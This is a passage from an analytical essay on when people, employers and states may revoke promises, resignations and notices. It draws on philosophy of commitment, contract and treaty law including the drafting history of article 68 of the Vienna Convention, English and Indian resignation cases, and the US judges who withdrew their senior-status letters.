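Whether he has wronged his older self depends on whether they are the same person. If they are, he gave away his own future property, and his later complaint is mostly regret. If they are different people, he gave away land that was going to belong to someone else, without asking. The wife's reason for refusing is also weaker in that case. Parfit (1973) argued that past commitments may bind a later self less if that self is only weakly connected to the earlier one. The more seriously she takes the idea of a corrupted later self, the harder it is to explain why that self should lose his land over a stranger's ideals. Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit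 thought and that living by his view of identity might be far harder than he allows.

Schofield uses the nobleman as an example of someone who violates a duty to himself by restricting his future choices. A general rule against restricting one's future choices is too strict, because it would also count against a long lease or a mortgage. More plausibly, the older man has a serious complaint only if the gift leaves him in real hardship, or if he has learned something about the estates that his younger self could not have known.

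### Free to reconsider, with reason not to

People who can release themselves from a commitment may still have good reason not to. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), analyses a resolution as an intention to do something together with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. A smoker who resolves to quit expects to want a cigarette on Friday night. She may also expect that by then she will sincerely judge that one more would do no harm. She is free to reconsider on Friday, but it would be irrational to do so, because she would be relying on the judgment that her resolution was meant to guard against.

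The same reasoning applies to the bakery. Wednesday afternoon, with the accounts open, is a better time to reconsider the vow than five o'clock on a Sunday morning. If the accounts show that Sunday opening will bankrupt the business, the owners should think again, because the vow was not meant to make them ignore that kind of information.

Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) points out a weakness in Holton's account. The intention not to be deflected is as open to temptation as the intention not to smoke, so it is unclear how the former protects the latter. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers a different explanation, on which the smoker should consider her disagreement with her own past judgment. That disagreement gives her good reason to doubt what she thinks on Friday, as disagreement with a sensible friend would. But it does not always favour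 the earlier judgment, since the nobleman's later opinion of land reform might be wiser.

Vows are even harder to reconsider. In *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, Liberman defines them as resolutions with no excusing conditions, which makes it puzzling that a sensible person would ever make one, since circumstances can change unexpectedly. She argues that a vow is rational only if it implicitly depends on a role or personal identification that the person can escape. For example, a monk under a vow of silence could not excuse himself for a week because he had interesting news, but he could end the vow by leaving the order, which is a much larger step than deciding to talk.

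The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Thomas Aquinas took vows to be promises made to God. The person making a vow was therefore not bound to himself alone, so Aquinas had less need to address the problem that people may be able to release themselves from promises made only to themselves.

### Intending what one expects to revoke

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) concerns the moment when a person makes a commitment. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have that intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, and you are then free to change your mind.

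By tomorrow afternoon you will have either won the million or lost it, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink. It is hard to see how you could intend to do something when you expect to have no reason to do it and to be free to avoid it. Saying "I will drink it" is not enough, because the billionaire is paying for the intention.

A resolution does not help much here, because the smoker has grounds to distrust her judgment on Friday night, whereas your judgment tomorrow afternoon will be sound. David Gauthier tried to change the standard of rationality instead. In theories that MacIntosh (2022) examines, he held that an action that does not advance a person's aims can still be rational if forming the intention to do it leads other people to advance them. On such a theory, drinking the toxin can be rational, because people who intend to drink it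 get the million. On the received theory, drinking it is rational only if doing so advances your aims, and by the afternoon it cannot.

Suppose a manufacturer announces in March that it will leave its market in September, hoping that a regulator will drop an investigation into its prices. The regulator drops it in April, and from then on the manufacturer has no reason of its own to leave. If it foresaw this in March and thought it was free to revoke its announcement, it could hardly have intended to leave. Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, holds that a promise expresses a resolution to act. On that view, if the announcement was a promise, it expressed a resolution that the manufacturer did not have.

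People can sincerely intend to do something they are free to cancel, such as taking a holiday. The difficulty arises when they can foresee that they will want to revoke the intention and will have no reason not to. The rules of Kavka's toxin puzzle forbid you to arrange a penalty for not drinking, but a manufacturer can agree to pay one if it stays, or give someone else a veto as the Russian did. A promise that it cannot revoke alone also helps, because the manufacturer will still have a reason to leave in September after the regulator has closed the file.

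### Annulling, retracting and amending

Suppose a landlord promises a tenant in January not to raise the rent that year, raises it in February, and in March wants to be rid of the promise. Annulment, retraction and amendment, which Caponetto (2018), in *Undoing things with words*, treats as speech acts about earlier speech acts, would leave her in different positions:

- **Annulment** may be open to her if the flat belongs to her sister and she had no authority over the rent. She may then never have made a valid promise about it, and the February increase did not break one.
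- **Retraction** in March, even if it succeeds, comes too late for the February increase, which was still a breach.
- **Amendment** could weaken her words, for example by turning "I promise" into "I'll try".

The conditions for taking back a speech act depend on the kind of act. An officer can usually withdraw his own order, but on most accounts of promising, a landlord who has made a promise to her tenant needs the tenant to release her. Weakening the promise should also require the tenant's consent, since otherwise the landlord could use amendments to escape a promise she cannot retract.

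A successful retraction ends only the duty to keep the promise. If the tenant turned down a cheaper flat because of the promise, anything the landlord owes her for that loss is a separate duty and remains. In *Nevermind*, Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024) model retraction as restoring the common ground of a conversation, meaning what the speakers jointly take for granted, to an earlier state. This model fits the duty better than it fits what people remember, because the tenant still knows that the landlord promised and then took it back, and she may well trust the next promise less.

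Quill Kukla and Dan Steinberg (2021) contrast retraction with disavowal, as when someone says "That's not who I am". A person who disavows an act tries to undo the fact that it was she who did it. They argue that this conflicts with retraction, which requires the speaker to treat the earlier words as her own. The older nobleman therefore cannot both disown the deed and retract it. If he says that the young socialist was someone else, he may complain that a stranger gave away his land, but he cannot retract the stranger's deed. To retract it he has to say that it was his, and then he has to accept the terms on which he signed it, including his wife's veto.

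Bussière-Caraes and colleagues also treat a retraction as a proposal, which other people can reject. Caponetto gives two political examples: Al Gore's "unconceding" to George W. Bush in 2000 and Nigel Farage's "unresignation" in May 2015. Gore's concession had no legal effect on the count, so Bush could not hold him to it. Farage's party had refused his resignation as leader and was glad to keep him. An employer that has already found a successor may be less willing to let an employee take back her resignation. Whether the employer's refusal counts depends on the rules under which she resigned, not on a theory of retraction.

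## Written rules on when a notice can be revoked

Two sets of written rules deal directly with employees who want to withdraw a resignation. One, section 715.202 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers civilian employees of the United States government. An agency may let an employee withdraw her resignation at any time before its effective date. It may refuse only if it has "a valid reason" and explains it to her. Valid reasons include administrative disruption and having hired, or committed to hire, a replacement. Avoiding dismissal proceedings is not a valid reason.

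Suppose the employee who resigned on a Monday works for such an agency. The agency would struggle to justify refusing a withdrawal on Thursday, when nobody has started looking for a successor, but could easily refuse one three weeks later, after hiring a replacement. The employer still decides, as it does under the CSP's advice to British physiotherapists, but here it has to identify some harm that the reversal would cause it. This is close to a reliance rule but slightly wider, because an agency can cite disruption even if it has not yet changed its position.

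The other rule is canon 189 of the Roman Catholic Church's Code of Canon Law, which covers resignation from church offices. Under its fourth paragraph, a person can revoke a resignation "as long as it has not taken effect". Nobody may refuse the revocation, unlike under the American rule. How long the person has to revoke depends on when the resignation takes effect, which the third paragraph defines. A resignation that needs a superior's acceptance, such as a parish priest's, takes effect when the superior accepts it, and it lapses if he does not do so within three months. The priest can therefore change his mind until his bishop accepts. A resignation that needs no acceptance takes effect once the person has properly communicated it, which may leave no time to revoke it.

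### Offers and undertakings

The German Civil Code has the earliest cut-off point. As the first section explained, section 130(1) lets the sender recall a notice but gives no general right to revoke it after receipt. The rule covers any declaration that a person must make to someone else, including a landlord's notice ending a lease and a merchant's offer. If a notice reaches the tenant's letterbox at nine and the revocation arrives at noon, the revocation is too late under the section's wording, even if the tenant comes home at six and opens the revocation first.

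Article 15 of the Vienna Convention on international sales lets an offeror withdraw any offer, even one described as irrevocable, if the withdrawal arrives no later than the offer. After the offer arrives, article 16 lets the offeror revoke it until the other side "has dispatched an acceptance". The contract is formed only when the acceptance arrives, so for a few days the offeror may be unable to revoke even though there is no contract yet. Article 16 also has two exceptions. The offeror cannot revoke if the offer indicates that it is irrevocable, for instance by "stating a fixed time for acceptance", or if the other side reasonably relied on the offer as irrevocable and acted on it. A builder who bases a bid on a supplier's quotation might qualify under the second exception before accepting the quotation.

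The exceptions make article 16 a compromise between English and German law. English law traditionally let an offeror revoke an offer he had promised to keep open, unless the other side had given something in return for the promise. German law binds an offeror once the offer is received, unless he has excluded being bound. The convention generally allows revocation, much as English law does, but is closer to German law when the offeror has given the other side reason to rely on him. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model contract rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, repeat this scheme in articles 2.1.3 and 2.1.4.

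Neither text helps much with a promise that asks for nothing in return, because such a promise does not invite an acceptance. Article II.–1:103 of the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of European model rules whose test resembles Stair's, covers this case. An undertaking intended "to be legally binding without acceptance" binds once it reaches its addressee or, if it is addressed to the public, once its maker makes it public. If the manufacturer's promise to leave the market on 1 September meets that test, the manufacturer could not revoke it unilaterally on 2 March, let alone on 1 July. However, scholars wrote these rules, and no legislature has enacted them as a code.

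### Taking back a refusal to perform

Under section 2-611 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales of goods, a party who has announced that he will not perform a contract can retract that announcement until his "next performance is due". He cannot retract if the other party has since cancelled, "materially changed his position", or otherwise indicated that he considers the refusal final.

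Hochster's employment as a courier was not a sale of goods, but section 2-611 shows how his case might have gone if De la Tour had withdrawn his refusal. Under a similar rule, De la Tour could have written a week later that he would employ Hochster after all, provided that Hochster had not taken other work or told him that the matter was closed. De la Tour could no longer have withdrawn his refusal once Hochster sued.

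The last of the three exceptions removes the uncertainty of a pure reliance rule, because the injured party can fix the cut-off point with a one-line letter, without spending money first. If he says and does nothing, he loses little by the retraction, and the section still gives him an allowance for any delay the refusal caused.

### How the law of treaties came to choose effect

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal from a treaty "at any time before it takes effect". The Court of Justice of the European Union later cited it in its ruling on Britain's notice to leave the EU. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists who draft texts on international law for the United Nations, wrote the article. According to its records, the drafters tried three different cut-off points in nine years.

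Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the special rapporteur who prepared the Commission's drafts on the topic, proposed in his *Report on the Law of Treaties* (1957) that a state could revoke its notice of withdrawal from a treaty until the notice took effect. However, the state needed the assent of any party that, because of the notice, "has itself given such a notification or has otherwise changed its position". This condition protected states that had relied on the notice.

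His successor, Sir Humphrey Waldock (1963), in *Second report on the law of treaties*, called the idea behind the proviso "clearly sound" but left the proviso out. He doubted that it was necessary, since any state that had followed the first state in giving notice could revoke its own notice too. This reasoning covers the first kind of state but not the second, such as one that has built customs posts because a trade treaty is ending. That state has no notice to revoke, and changing its mind would not recover the money it spent.

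Waldock also removed Fitzmaurice's rule against conditional notices. He argued that if a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect, it may also specify in advance an event that will revoke it. On this view, "We withdraw in December unless you lower your tariffs" is an ordinary notice that includes the condition for its own revocation. A notice with a trigger, such as "we withdraw if you raise your tariffs", is less straightforward. Waldock thought such a condition might affect the date on which the state had effectively given notice. If it did, the notice period might start only when the tariffs rose, so the other parties would still have their full time to prepare.

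In draft article 50, the International Law Commission (1963) allowed a party to revoke a notice freely before it takes effect, and called this "a small point of substance". Someone on the Commission asked whether the rule should protect parties that had taken preparatory measures. The Commission answered that the right to revoke was implicit in the notice period. If a treaty requires six months' notice, the other parties know that the notice is not yet effective and will prepare with that in mind.

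The draft did not cover statements that a government merely makes in public. The Commission noted that states in moments of tension sometimes announce or threaten the end of a treaty in statements not addressed to the other party, and it insisted that these could not replace a formal communication. Under the draft, a minister who tells reporters that her country is leaving a treaty has therefore not given notice, so there is no notice to revoke.

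### Three objections and a reversal

Six governments then commented on draft article 50, and Waldock (1965) collected their comments in *Fifth Report on the Law of Treaties*. Portugal found the article's principles acceptable, Israel and the Netherlands raised points only about the form and communication of the notice, and Sweden, the United States and Poland objected to free revocation.

Sweden accepted the rule for cases such as breach but not for an ordinary notice under a treaty's withdrawal clause. Such clauses require advance notice so that the other parties have time to adapt, which they cannot do with confidence if the departure may never happen. Sweden added that a state could in practice give notice as a precaution and put off its decision for six months, until the day before the notice took effect.

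The United States described how a state could use revocation to trick another into staying in a treaty. Suppose that a treaty between two states runs for five years at a time, and that either can end it by giving notice before 30 June of the fifth year. State B plans to do so. State A, which wants to keep the treaty, learns of this and gives notice itself in May. B sees no need to send a second notice, and the deadline passes. In August A revokes its notice, and B is bound for five more years by a treaty it meant to end. Waldock's earlier argument does not help B, because B has no notice of its own to maintain or revoke. B could have protected itself by sending a notice anyway, but a rule requiring a state to end a treaty that the other side has already ended would be strange.

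The American proposal restricted revocation only if the notice would end the treaty for everyone, a narrower limit than the complaint suggests. In that case, the other party to a bilateral treaty could block the revocation, as could more than a third of the other parties to a multilateral one. A state that had given notice to leave a large convention could usually still have revoked its notice, because its departure would not have ended the convention for the others.

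Poland wanted every revocation to require the other party's clear consent. It pointed out that states can use withdrawal, especially from a bilateral treaty, as political or economic pressure, and that the other parties need to adapt to a treaty's continuing as well as to its ending.

Waldock was persuaded, and he preferred the Polish formula to the American one, which he found rather complex. He redrafted the article so that once a notice had been communicated, the state could revoke it "only with the consent of the other parties" unless the treaty provided otherwise. In 1963 he had defended setting the cut-off at the time the notice took effect, but he now proposed moving it to the time the notice was received.

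The Commission did not follow him. Draft article 64 in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) restored free revocation before effect. The commentary acknowledges the governments' criticism and agrees that one purpose of a notice period is to let other parties adjust. It then gives four reasons for keeping the rule:

- the considerations in favour of encouraging states to revoke such notices are "so strong" that freedom should be the general rule;
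- the right to revoke is implicit in the fact that the notice takes effect only later;
- parties that need a different rule can write one into their treaty;
- parties that know the notice is not yet final will allow for this in their preparations.

The second reason is weak because a delay before effect is compatible with a power to revoke but doesn't imply one. Under the German Civil Code, for example, a tenant's notice takes effect later but binds the tenant from the day it arrives. The fourth reason comes close to supporting Sweden's point. If sensible states hold back their preparations because the notice may be revoked, the notice period no longer serves the purpose the Commission gave it.

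The third reason is better. Two states that fear the American trick can agree that notices are final and say so in the treaty they are already negotiating. Such a clause does little for treaties concluded before anyone thought of the problem, but those treaties would need some default rule anyway.

The first reason matters most, and the commentary does not spell it out. One consideration is presumably that revocation keeps a treaty in force and gives the parties a reason to keep talking after one of them has announced that it is leaving. Another is that requiring consent lets a single party block a revocation that all the others want. Waldock's rule and the Commission's give the same result unless some party wants the state to leave, because otherwise every party will consent. But in a treaty with a hundred parties, Waldock's wording could have allowed one hostile neighbour to force out a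 state that had changed its mind, against the wishes of the other ninety-eight. That is a strong objection to requiring consent in multilateral treaties, though not in bilateral ones, where the only other party is also the one that has prepared for the treaty to end.

The 1966 article was also broader than the 1963 one, applying to claims that a treaty was invalid or that the other side had broken it, as well as to notices under a withdrawal clause. Free revocation is easiest to defend for claims of invalidity or breach, as even Sweden accepted, because a state that withdraws an accusation of breach is usually settling a dispute.

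The paragraph on revocation in the 1963 article began "Unless the treaty otherwise provides". The 1966 article omits these words, although the International Law Commission still included the qualification when explaining the rule in the commentary.

The diplomatic conference of 1968 and 1969 then kept free revocation. The United Nations (1971) index of conference documents lists amendments put to the plenary on draft articles 61 and 63, but none that names article 64. Draft article 64 became article 68, with the same operative words and new cross-references.

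### Why the drafters chose differently

| Rule | Cut-off point | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, s. 130(1) | Receipt | An offeror can state that the offer does not bind him |
| Draft Common Frame of Reference, II.–1:103 | Receipt, or publication if addressed to the public | Only if the maker intended to be bound without acceptance |
| Vienna Sales Convention, arts 15–16; UNIDROIT Principles, arts 2.1.3–2.1.4 | Dispatch of an acceptance | Receipt if the offer is irrevocable; reliance if it was reasonable |
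| Uniform Commercial Code, s. 2-611 | Reliance, cancellation or a statement that the refusal is final | In any case, no later than the next performance due |
| 5 CFR 715.202 | Effect | The agency may refuse earlier for a valid reason |
| Canon 189 § 4 | Effect | Effect may come with acceptance or with communication |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, art. 68 | Effect | The treaty may provide otherwise |

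The rules differ largely in who bears the burden when the maker of a notice changes his mind. Under the German rule hardly anyone does, because the maker can revoke only before the statement could have influenced the addressee. Section 2-611 gives him longer, but he bears the risk that the other side has already acted on the statement. Article 68 puts the burden on the other parties, which may have prepared for nothing. The American regulation divides it case by case, which requires an employer that will give honest reasons and someone to check them.

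Whether revoking would restore an earlier agreement also matters. The rules that let the maker revoke at the latest stage mostly concern people and states that want to return to a treaty, a sale or a government agency post that both sides once agreed to. The Draft Common Frame of Reference, by contrast, binds the maker of a new undertaking once the other party receives it.

This pattern has exceptions. German law applies the same early cut-off to a landlord's notice and a merchant's offer, although revoking the notice preserves a lease and revoking the offer prevents a sale. The Vienna Sales Convention lets offers be revoked fairly freely, although revoking an offer neither creates nor restores anything. This is probably because the addressee of an offer can protect himself by accepting it. A competitor that receives a gratuitous promise and a customer that receives notice have no comparable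 protection.

A code is good evidence that its drafters chose a rule for one kind of statement, and any commentary they left may also show why. But the code cannot show that the rule is right for another kind of statement. The history of article 68 suggests that even the original choice should not be treated as obvious. Between 1957 and 1966, the proposed cut-off moved from reliance to effect, then to receipt, then back to effect. Treaties had not changed during that time, and the main argument on each side had already been raised by 1963.

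The reasons behind a rule apply elsewhere only where the facts are similar. If the manufacturer's supply agreement requires six months' notice, its customer is in much the same position as a party to a treaty. The customer knew about the notice period and could have asked for a clause making notices final, so the Commission's third reason carries some weight against the customer, even one that has already re-tooled. But the competitor that received an unsolicited promise had no agreement in which to ask for such a clause. Revoking that promise in July would restore no earlier bargain between the two companies and would benefit only the manufacturer.

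## Court decisions on resignations and notices to quit

Courts in England and India have reached opposite results on resignations, largely without a written rule as direct as canon 189 or the American regulation. In England, an employee who has given notice needs her employer's agreement to withdraw it, while in India she can usually withdraw it on her own until the day she is due to leave.

### Why notice binds its giver in England

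The leading case on tenancies is *Tayleur v Wildin* (1868), in which Wildin had guaranteed the rent of a farmer named Morgan. According to vLex's *Lower v Sorrell*, the landlord gave Morgan notice to quit in September 1865 because he was behind with the rent. Morgan paid the arrears, the landlord withdrew the notice the following February, and Morgan stayed on the farm.

Nearly Legal's *Ending it all or not* (2013) quotes Chief Baron Kelly's ruling that whoever receives a notice to quit "is entitled to insist upon it", so both sides must consent to its withdrawal. He reasoned that their consent makes a new agreement, under which a new tenancy begins when the old one expires. The ruling helped Wildin, who had guaranteed the payments of the tenant, Morgan, under the old agreement.

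The second step does not follow from the first, because a court could require both sides to consent and still hold that the old tenancy continues, which is presumably what most landlords and tenants think they are agreeing to. In *Lower v Sorrell*, a later dispute about a farm, a judge said he would have found that argument attractive if earlier decisions had left him free to accept it.

English courts also require consent to withdraw notice in employment cases. In Employment Cases Update's *C.F. Capital PLC v Willoughby* (2011), Lord Justice Rimer cited *Riordan v War Office* (1959) for the rule that an employer cannot withdraw a notice of dismissal unilaterally. Catherine Willoughby had worked for a finance broker for 18 years when it asked whether she would become self-employed. She was interested but wanted to see the terms. On 22 December 2008, her manager instead sent her a letter ending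 her employment on 31 December, with an agency agreement to sign. On 5 January, she told the firm, on legal advice, that the letter had ended her job. The firm replied that there had been a misunderstanding and that she could continue as before. The Court of Appeal held that the firm had meant to dismiss her and could not withdraw the dismissal without her agreement.

The firm changed its mind five days after the date in its letter, so it would have been too late even if revocation were allowed until the moment of effect. *Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (Stout, 2023) discusses an earlier appeal, *Denham v United Glass*, that is a better test of the rule. In *Denham*, an employee gave a supervisor a letter of resignation, then withdrew it orally before the personnel department had read it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the resignation stood.

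It reasoned that giving notice is "a unilateral act". The employee has a contractual right to leave on notice, and the employer cannot refuse once she has used it. The House of Lords relied on the same feature in a tenancy case reported by the Legal Action Group. The freeholders had arranged with their tenants to serve a notice to quit that the tenants would not oppose, so that the freeholders could recover the land from a subtenant. The Court of Appeal treated this as a surrender by agreement, which would have left the subtenancy in place. The Lords disagreed because a notice to quit, unlike a surrender, takes effect whether or not the recipient consents.

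An employee can resign without her employer's agreement, but she needs that agreement to withdraw her notice. The best explanation is that giving notice changes the employer's legal position at once. Before she gave notice, the employer had to go on employing her indefinitely. Afterwards, its duties end on a known date, and withdrawing the notice would extend them without its agreement. The contract gave her a power to end those duties, and she has already used it.

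A business tenant in *In re 14 Grafton Street London W1* (1971) had served a formal reply to his landlord's notice. When the law changed, he tried to withdraw the reply to claim compensation under the new rules. Mr Justice Brightman held that the reply was irrevocable because the landlord had already gained an unconditional right to possession.

Saying that the power to give notice has been used up does not explain why the law should let an employer hold an employee to her resignation from the first day. The employer had agreed to employ her indefinitely, so if she withdraws her notice, it is left with the arrangement it agreed to. The practical reason for the English rule is certainty, because it lets an employer advertise the job on the morning the letter arrives.

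Oddly, the rule also gives people who break their contracts more freedom to change their minds than people who follow them. In *Kwik-Fit v Lineham* (1992), the Employment Appeal Tribunal treated a resignation as a repudiation, which ends the contract only if the employer accepts it. Stout rejected this because an employee who leaves on proper notice breaks no contract, and her notice ends the contract without the employer's acceptance. She therefore cannot change her mind after giving notice, while someone like De la Tour can withdraw his refusal to perform until his courier accepts it.

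### Words spoken in anger

Mr Omar supervised sessions at a legal advice centre. His employer said he resigned three times in February 2020. The first two times, his manager told him to calm down and refused to accept his resignation. On 19 February, after a row about holiday dates, he swore at her and gave a month's notice. The chief executive met them both that afternoon. According to Omar, they agreed that they could still work together, "as these fallouts happen".

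Two days later the chief executive told the employee that the manager could no longer work with him and that his resignation stood. The employee agreed to put it in writing, but on 23 February he retracted it by email. The employer refused the retraction and treated his employment as ending on 18 March.

He had a strong reason to contest this. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, only a dismissed employee can claim unfair dismissal, and an ordinary resignation is not a dismissal. If an employer can hold someone to a resignation, it can therefore remove an employee it no longer wants without justifying a dismissal. But an employee who can always withdraw a resignation can use resigning as a threat. A member of the centre's human resources staff complained about Omar "threatening his resignation and then taking it back".

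Earlier judges had described a "special circumstances" exception for words said in the heat of the moment, but Stout held that there is no such exception. A tribunal must ask whether, when the employee spoke, a reasonable person in the employer's position would have thought he really intended to resign. Anger is relevant, but many people who resign angrily mean it. The employee's later conduct matters only as evidence of what he appeared to intend at the time. A prompt retraction may suggest that he never meant to resign, while a late one is more likely to show a change of mind, which has no legal effect.

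On this view, the exception that CSP describes to physiotherapists involves only annulment, not retraction. An employee who shouts "I quit" and apologises ten minutes later may keep her job, but only because a tribunal may find that she never gave notice.

Stout acknowledged that it is hard in practice to distinguish words that were never really meant from a change of mind. In *Martin v Yeoman Aggregates* (1983), a director dismissed an employee during an argument and withdrew the dismissal within five minutes, after realising that he had ignored the disciplinary procedure. The tribunals found no dismissal. Denham, who was stressed and depressed, withdrew a resignation over a weekend and lost the case. Stout saw no principled reason for the different outcomes and thought *Martin* was the case inconsistent with the others.

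In *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Mackay* (1989), an employee quarrelled with her superior, said she was leaving, and then wrote a clear letter of resignation. Three weeks later she asked to withdraw it. The Court of Session held her to her resignation because she'd had a chance to reconsider what she had said in anger and had confirmed it in writing.

Stout sent Omar's case back for a fresh hearing because the first tribunal had not established what he said during the row or what happened at the meetings afterwards. Under the English rule, these details matter more than how soon he asked for his job back. If his employer understood on the afternoon of the 19th that he had not meant to resign, he had no resignation to retract on the 23rd.

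### The Indian rule

Satish Chandra, a judge of the Allahabad High Court, wrote to the President of India on 7 May 1977, resigning with effect from 1 August. On 15 July he wrote again to cancel the resignation. An advocate, Gopal Chandra Misra, argued that the judge could no longer hold office, and the High Court agreed. In *Union of India v Gopal Chandra Misra* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by four to one.

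Legitquest's *Shambhu Murari Sinha v. Project & Development India Ltd. & Another* quotes the majority's general principle that a person can withdraw a "prospective" resignation at any time before it becomes effective, unless the law, a contract or the constitution forbids it. In the majority's view, a resignation becomes effective only when it ends the person's job or term of office. On 15 July, Chandra still had more than two weeks left as a judge, so the majority considered that he had only announced an intention to resign.

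Justice Fazal Ali dissented. He thought that the constitution gave a judge the power to resign by writing to the President, and that the judge had fully exercised this power once the letter was received. Because the constitution had no provision for withdrawing the letter, he concluded that judges, including Chandra, had no power to do so, whereas the majority took the same silence to permit withdrawal. Fazal Ali's reasoning is very close to the English reasoning.

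The majority's description fits some letters better than others. "I intend to resign in August" announces a plan, and an English tribunal would not treat it as notice. "I resign with effect from 1 August" is more naturally read as a resignation with delayed effect. The majority's stronger point is that the judge remained in office. But an English employee also remains in her job while she works out her notice, so still holding the post does not settle the matter without a further reason for letting the person keep it.

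Later Indian cases extended the principle beyond judges. In *Shambhu Murari Sinha*, the Supreme Court applied it to an employee leaving under a company's voluntary retirement scheme, which did not say that an accepted application was final. The company's lawyer raised the company's financial burden, but the Court said it did not need to consider this.

In a case from February 2024, a college had accepted an employee's resignation and called it "final, binding and irrevocable". The Supreme Court of India (2024) held that these words were unilateral and did not prevent the employee from withdrawing the resignation before its effective date. The lower courts had relied on a House of Lords decision about a clergyman's resignation and, according to the Supreme Court, on estoppel, which can stop someone going back on words that another person has relied on. The Supreme Court distinguished the clergyman's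 case and set aside the orders against the employee. An Indian employer therefore cannot make a resignation final merely by calling it final in the acceptance.

A rule that already applies to the employee can limit the freedom to withdraw a notice. *Balram Gupta v. Union Of India And Another* (Legitquest) concerned a pension rule under which a government servant could withdraw notice of retirement only with official approval. The Supreme Court said that the normal freedom to withdraw did not apply in full force, but it ruled for Gupta because the authority had no good reason to refuse him. He had changed his mind quickly, and the Court remarked that the case would have been different if the administration had already arranged for someone else to do his job.

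### Three American judges

Federal judges in the United States hold office for life but can take senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which they still hear cases and the president chooses a replacement. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, three judges withdrew letters telling President Biden that they would take senior status once the Senate confirmed a successor, with no date set.

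| Judge | First letter | Nominee | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Cogburn, district judge, North Carolina | 25 February 2022 | None | 25 November 2024 |
| Algenon Marbley, district judge, Ohio | 23 October 2023 | None | 8 November 2024 |
| James Wynn, appeals judge, Fourth Circuit | January 2024 | Ryan Park, July 2024; withdrawn after the election | 13 December 2024 |

Marbley and Cogburn both withdrew their earlier letters, and Marbley wrote that he would continue in active service. Wynn told Biden that "after careful consideration" he had decided to stay, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) mocked as code for further consideration of the election. The ABA Journal's *4th Circuit judge's decision to unretire leads to ethics complaint by conservative* reported that, by the time Wynn wrote, it was clear that the Senate would not confirm a successor before Trump took office.

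The Article III Project, a conservative group, filed misconduct complaints against all three judges. It called Wynn's reversal politically motivated in *A3P Files Judicial Misconduct Complaint Against U.S. Circuit Judge James A. Wynn*. Debra Ann Livingston, chief judge of the Second Circuit, dismissed every complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Who ‘Unretired’ After Trump Win Didn’t Breach Ethics Code* (2025). Two of her orders, both dated 6 October 2025, do not name the judge, but the dates in them fit Marbley and Cogburn.

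In the order that appears to concern Marbley, Livingston (2025), in *In re Charge of Judicial Misconduct*, found no rule telling judges when to retire or forbidding them to reconsider. She also found that the timing of a decision does not by itself suggest misconduct. If it did, a judge who retired under a president she liked would invite the same inquiry as one who stayed on under a president she disliked. Livingston did not decide whether the election had influenced him. Even if it had, no authority had warned judges that privately considering an election could be misconduct. She reached the same conclusion for the same reasons in the order that appears to concern Cogburn.

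These orders concern judicial ethics, so they do not establish that the letters were legally revocable. But even the complainants conceded that a judge may properly change his mind about stepping down, and objected only to doing so because of an election. Everyone involved therefore seems to have assumed that the judges could withdraw their letters until the Senate confirmed a successor.

Livingston called such withdrawals "unusual and unfortunate", because officials may have spent time looking for a successor, even when the president has not nominated one. Wynn's withdrawal probably wasted the most time, since Park had spent months as a nominee. But making a resignation depend on a successor's confirmation limits the harm, because the seat is never left empty and a judge who changes his mind before the confirmation does not displace anyone who has taken it. It also lets him wait to see which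 president will choose his replacement before deciding whether to leave.

### One employee under both rules

Suppose an employee gives three months' notice on 1 March in a calm, clear letter, then asks on 1 April to stay. Neither her contract nor any statute covers withdrawal of notice. In one version the employer has not started looking for a replacement, and in the other it has hired one, who starts on 1 June.

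| | No replacement | Replacement hired |
|---|---|---|
| England | She leaves on 1 June unless the employer agrees to keep her | The same |
| India | She keeps her job | The same |

Hiring a replacement does not change the legal result in England or India. In England it affects only whether the employer is likely to agree to the withdrawal, since an employer with an empty post may be glad to have the employee back. In India, if the employee withdraws, the employer has two people for one job and must bear the cost. The replacement matters legally only where a rule makes withdrawal depend on approval, as in *Balram Gupta* or under the American regulation for federal employees.

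Other facts change the results. If the English employee had resigned by shouting across the office and apologised before lunch, a tribunal might find that she never gave notice. If the Indian employee's contract said that notice was final once given, she would lose her power to withdraw it. She would also lose it if she resigned with immediate effect and her employment had already ended as a result.

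Neither rule works well in both versions. The English employer can insist that the employee leave even when keeping her would cause it no difficulty, and the Indian employer may have to keep her after promising her job to somebody else. English law gives both sides a firm leaving date, which helps the new employee, who may have resigned from another job to take this one.

If a court must choose one of the two rules as a default, the Indian rule is easier for the party it disadvantages to change by contract. Employers usually write the contract, so an Indian employer that wants notices to be final can say so there. Few English employees can negotiate a right to withdraw notice.

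## Treaty withdrawal notices: the Brexit ruling and notices taken back

On 29 March 2017 the British prime minister notified the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the EU's member states, that the United Kingdom intended to leave. On 10 December 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Wightman and Others v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* that Britain could take the notice back without the other members' agreement. It would have needed their agreement if the English rules on resignations had applied.

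The case began in Scotland, where Andy Wightman, a member of the Scottish Parliament, and six others asked the Court of Session whether Britain could revoke its notice. The British government replied that the question was hypothetical because it had no wish to revoke, and it never took a position on the answer. The Scottish judges referred the question to the European Court of Justice anyway. The House of Commons would soon have to vote on an exit agreement, and the judges thought its members should know whether staying in the EU was an option, as well as leaving with or without the agreement.

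Vidmar (2019), in *Unilateral Revocability in Wightman*, criticises the Court of Justice for accepting the case with little discussion of whether there was a real dispute. The Court therefore ruled without an actual revocation before it, so it never had to judge a government's motives for revoking.

### From "intention" to a right to stay

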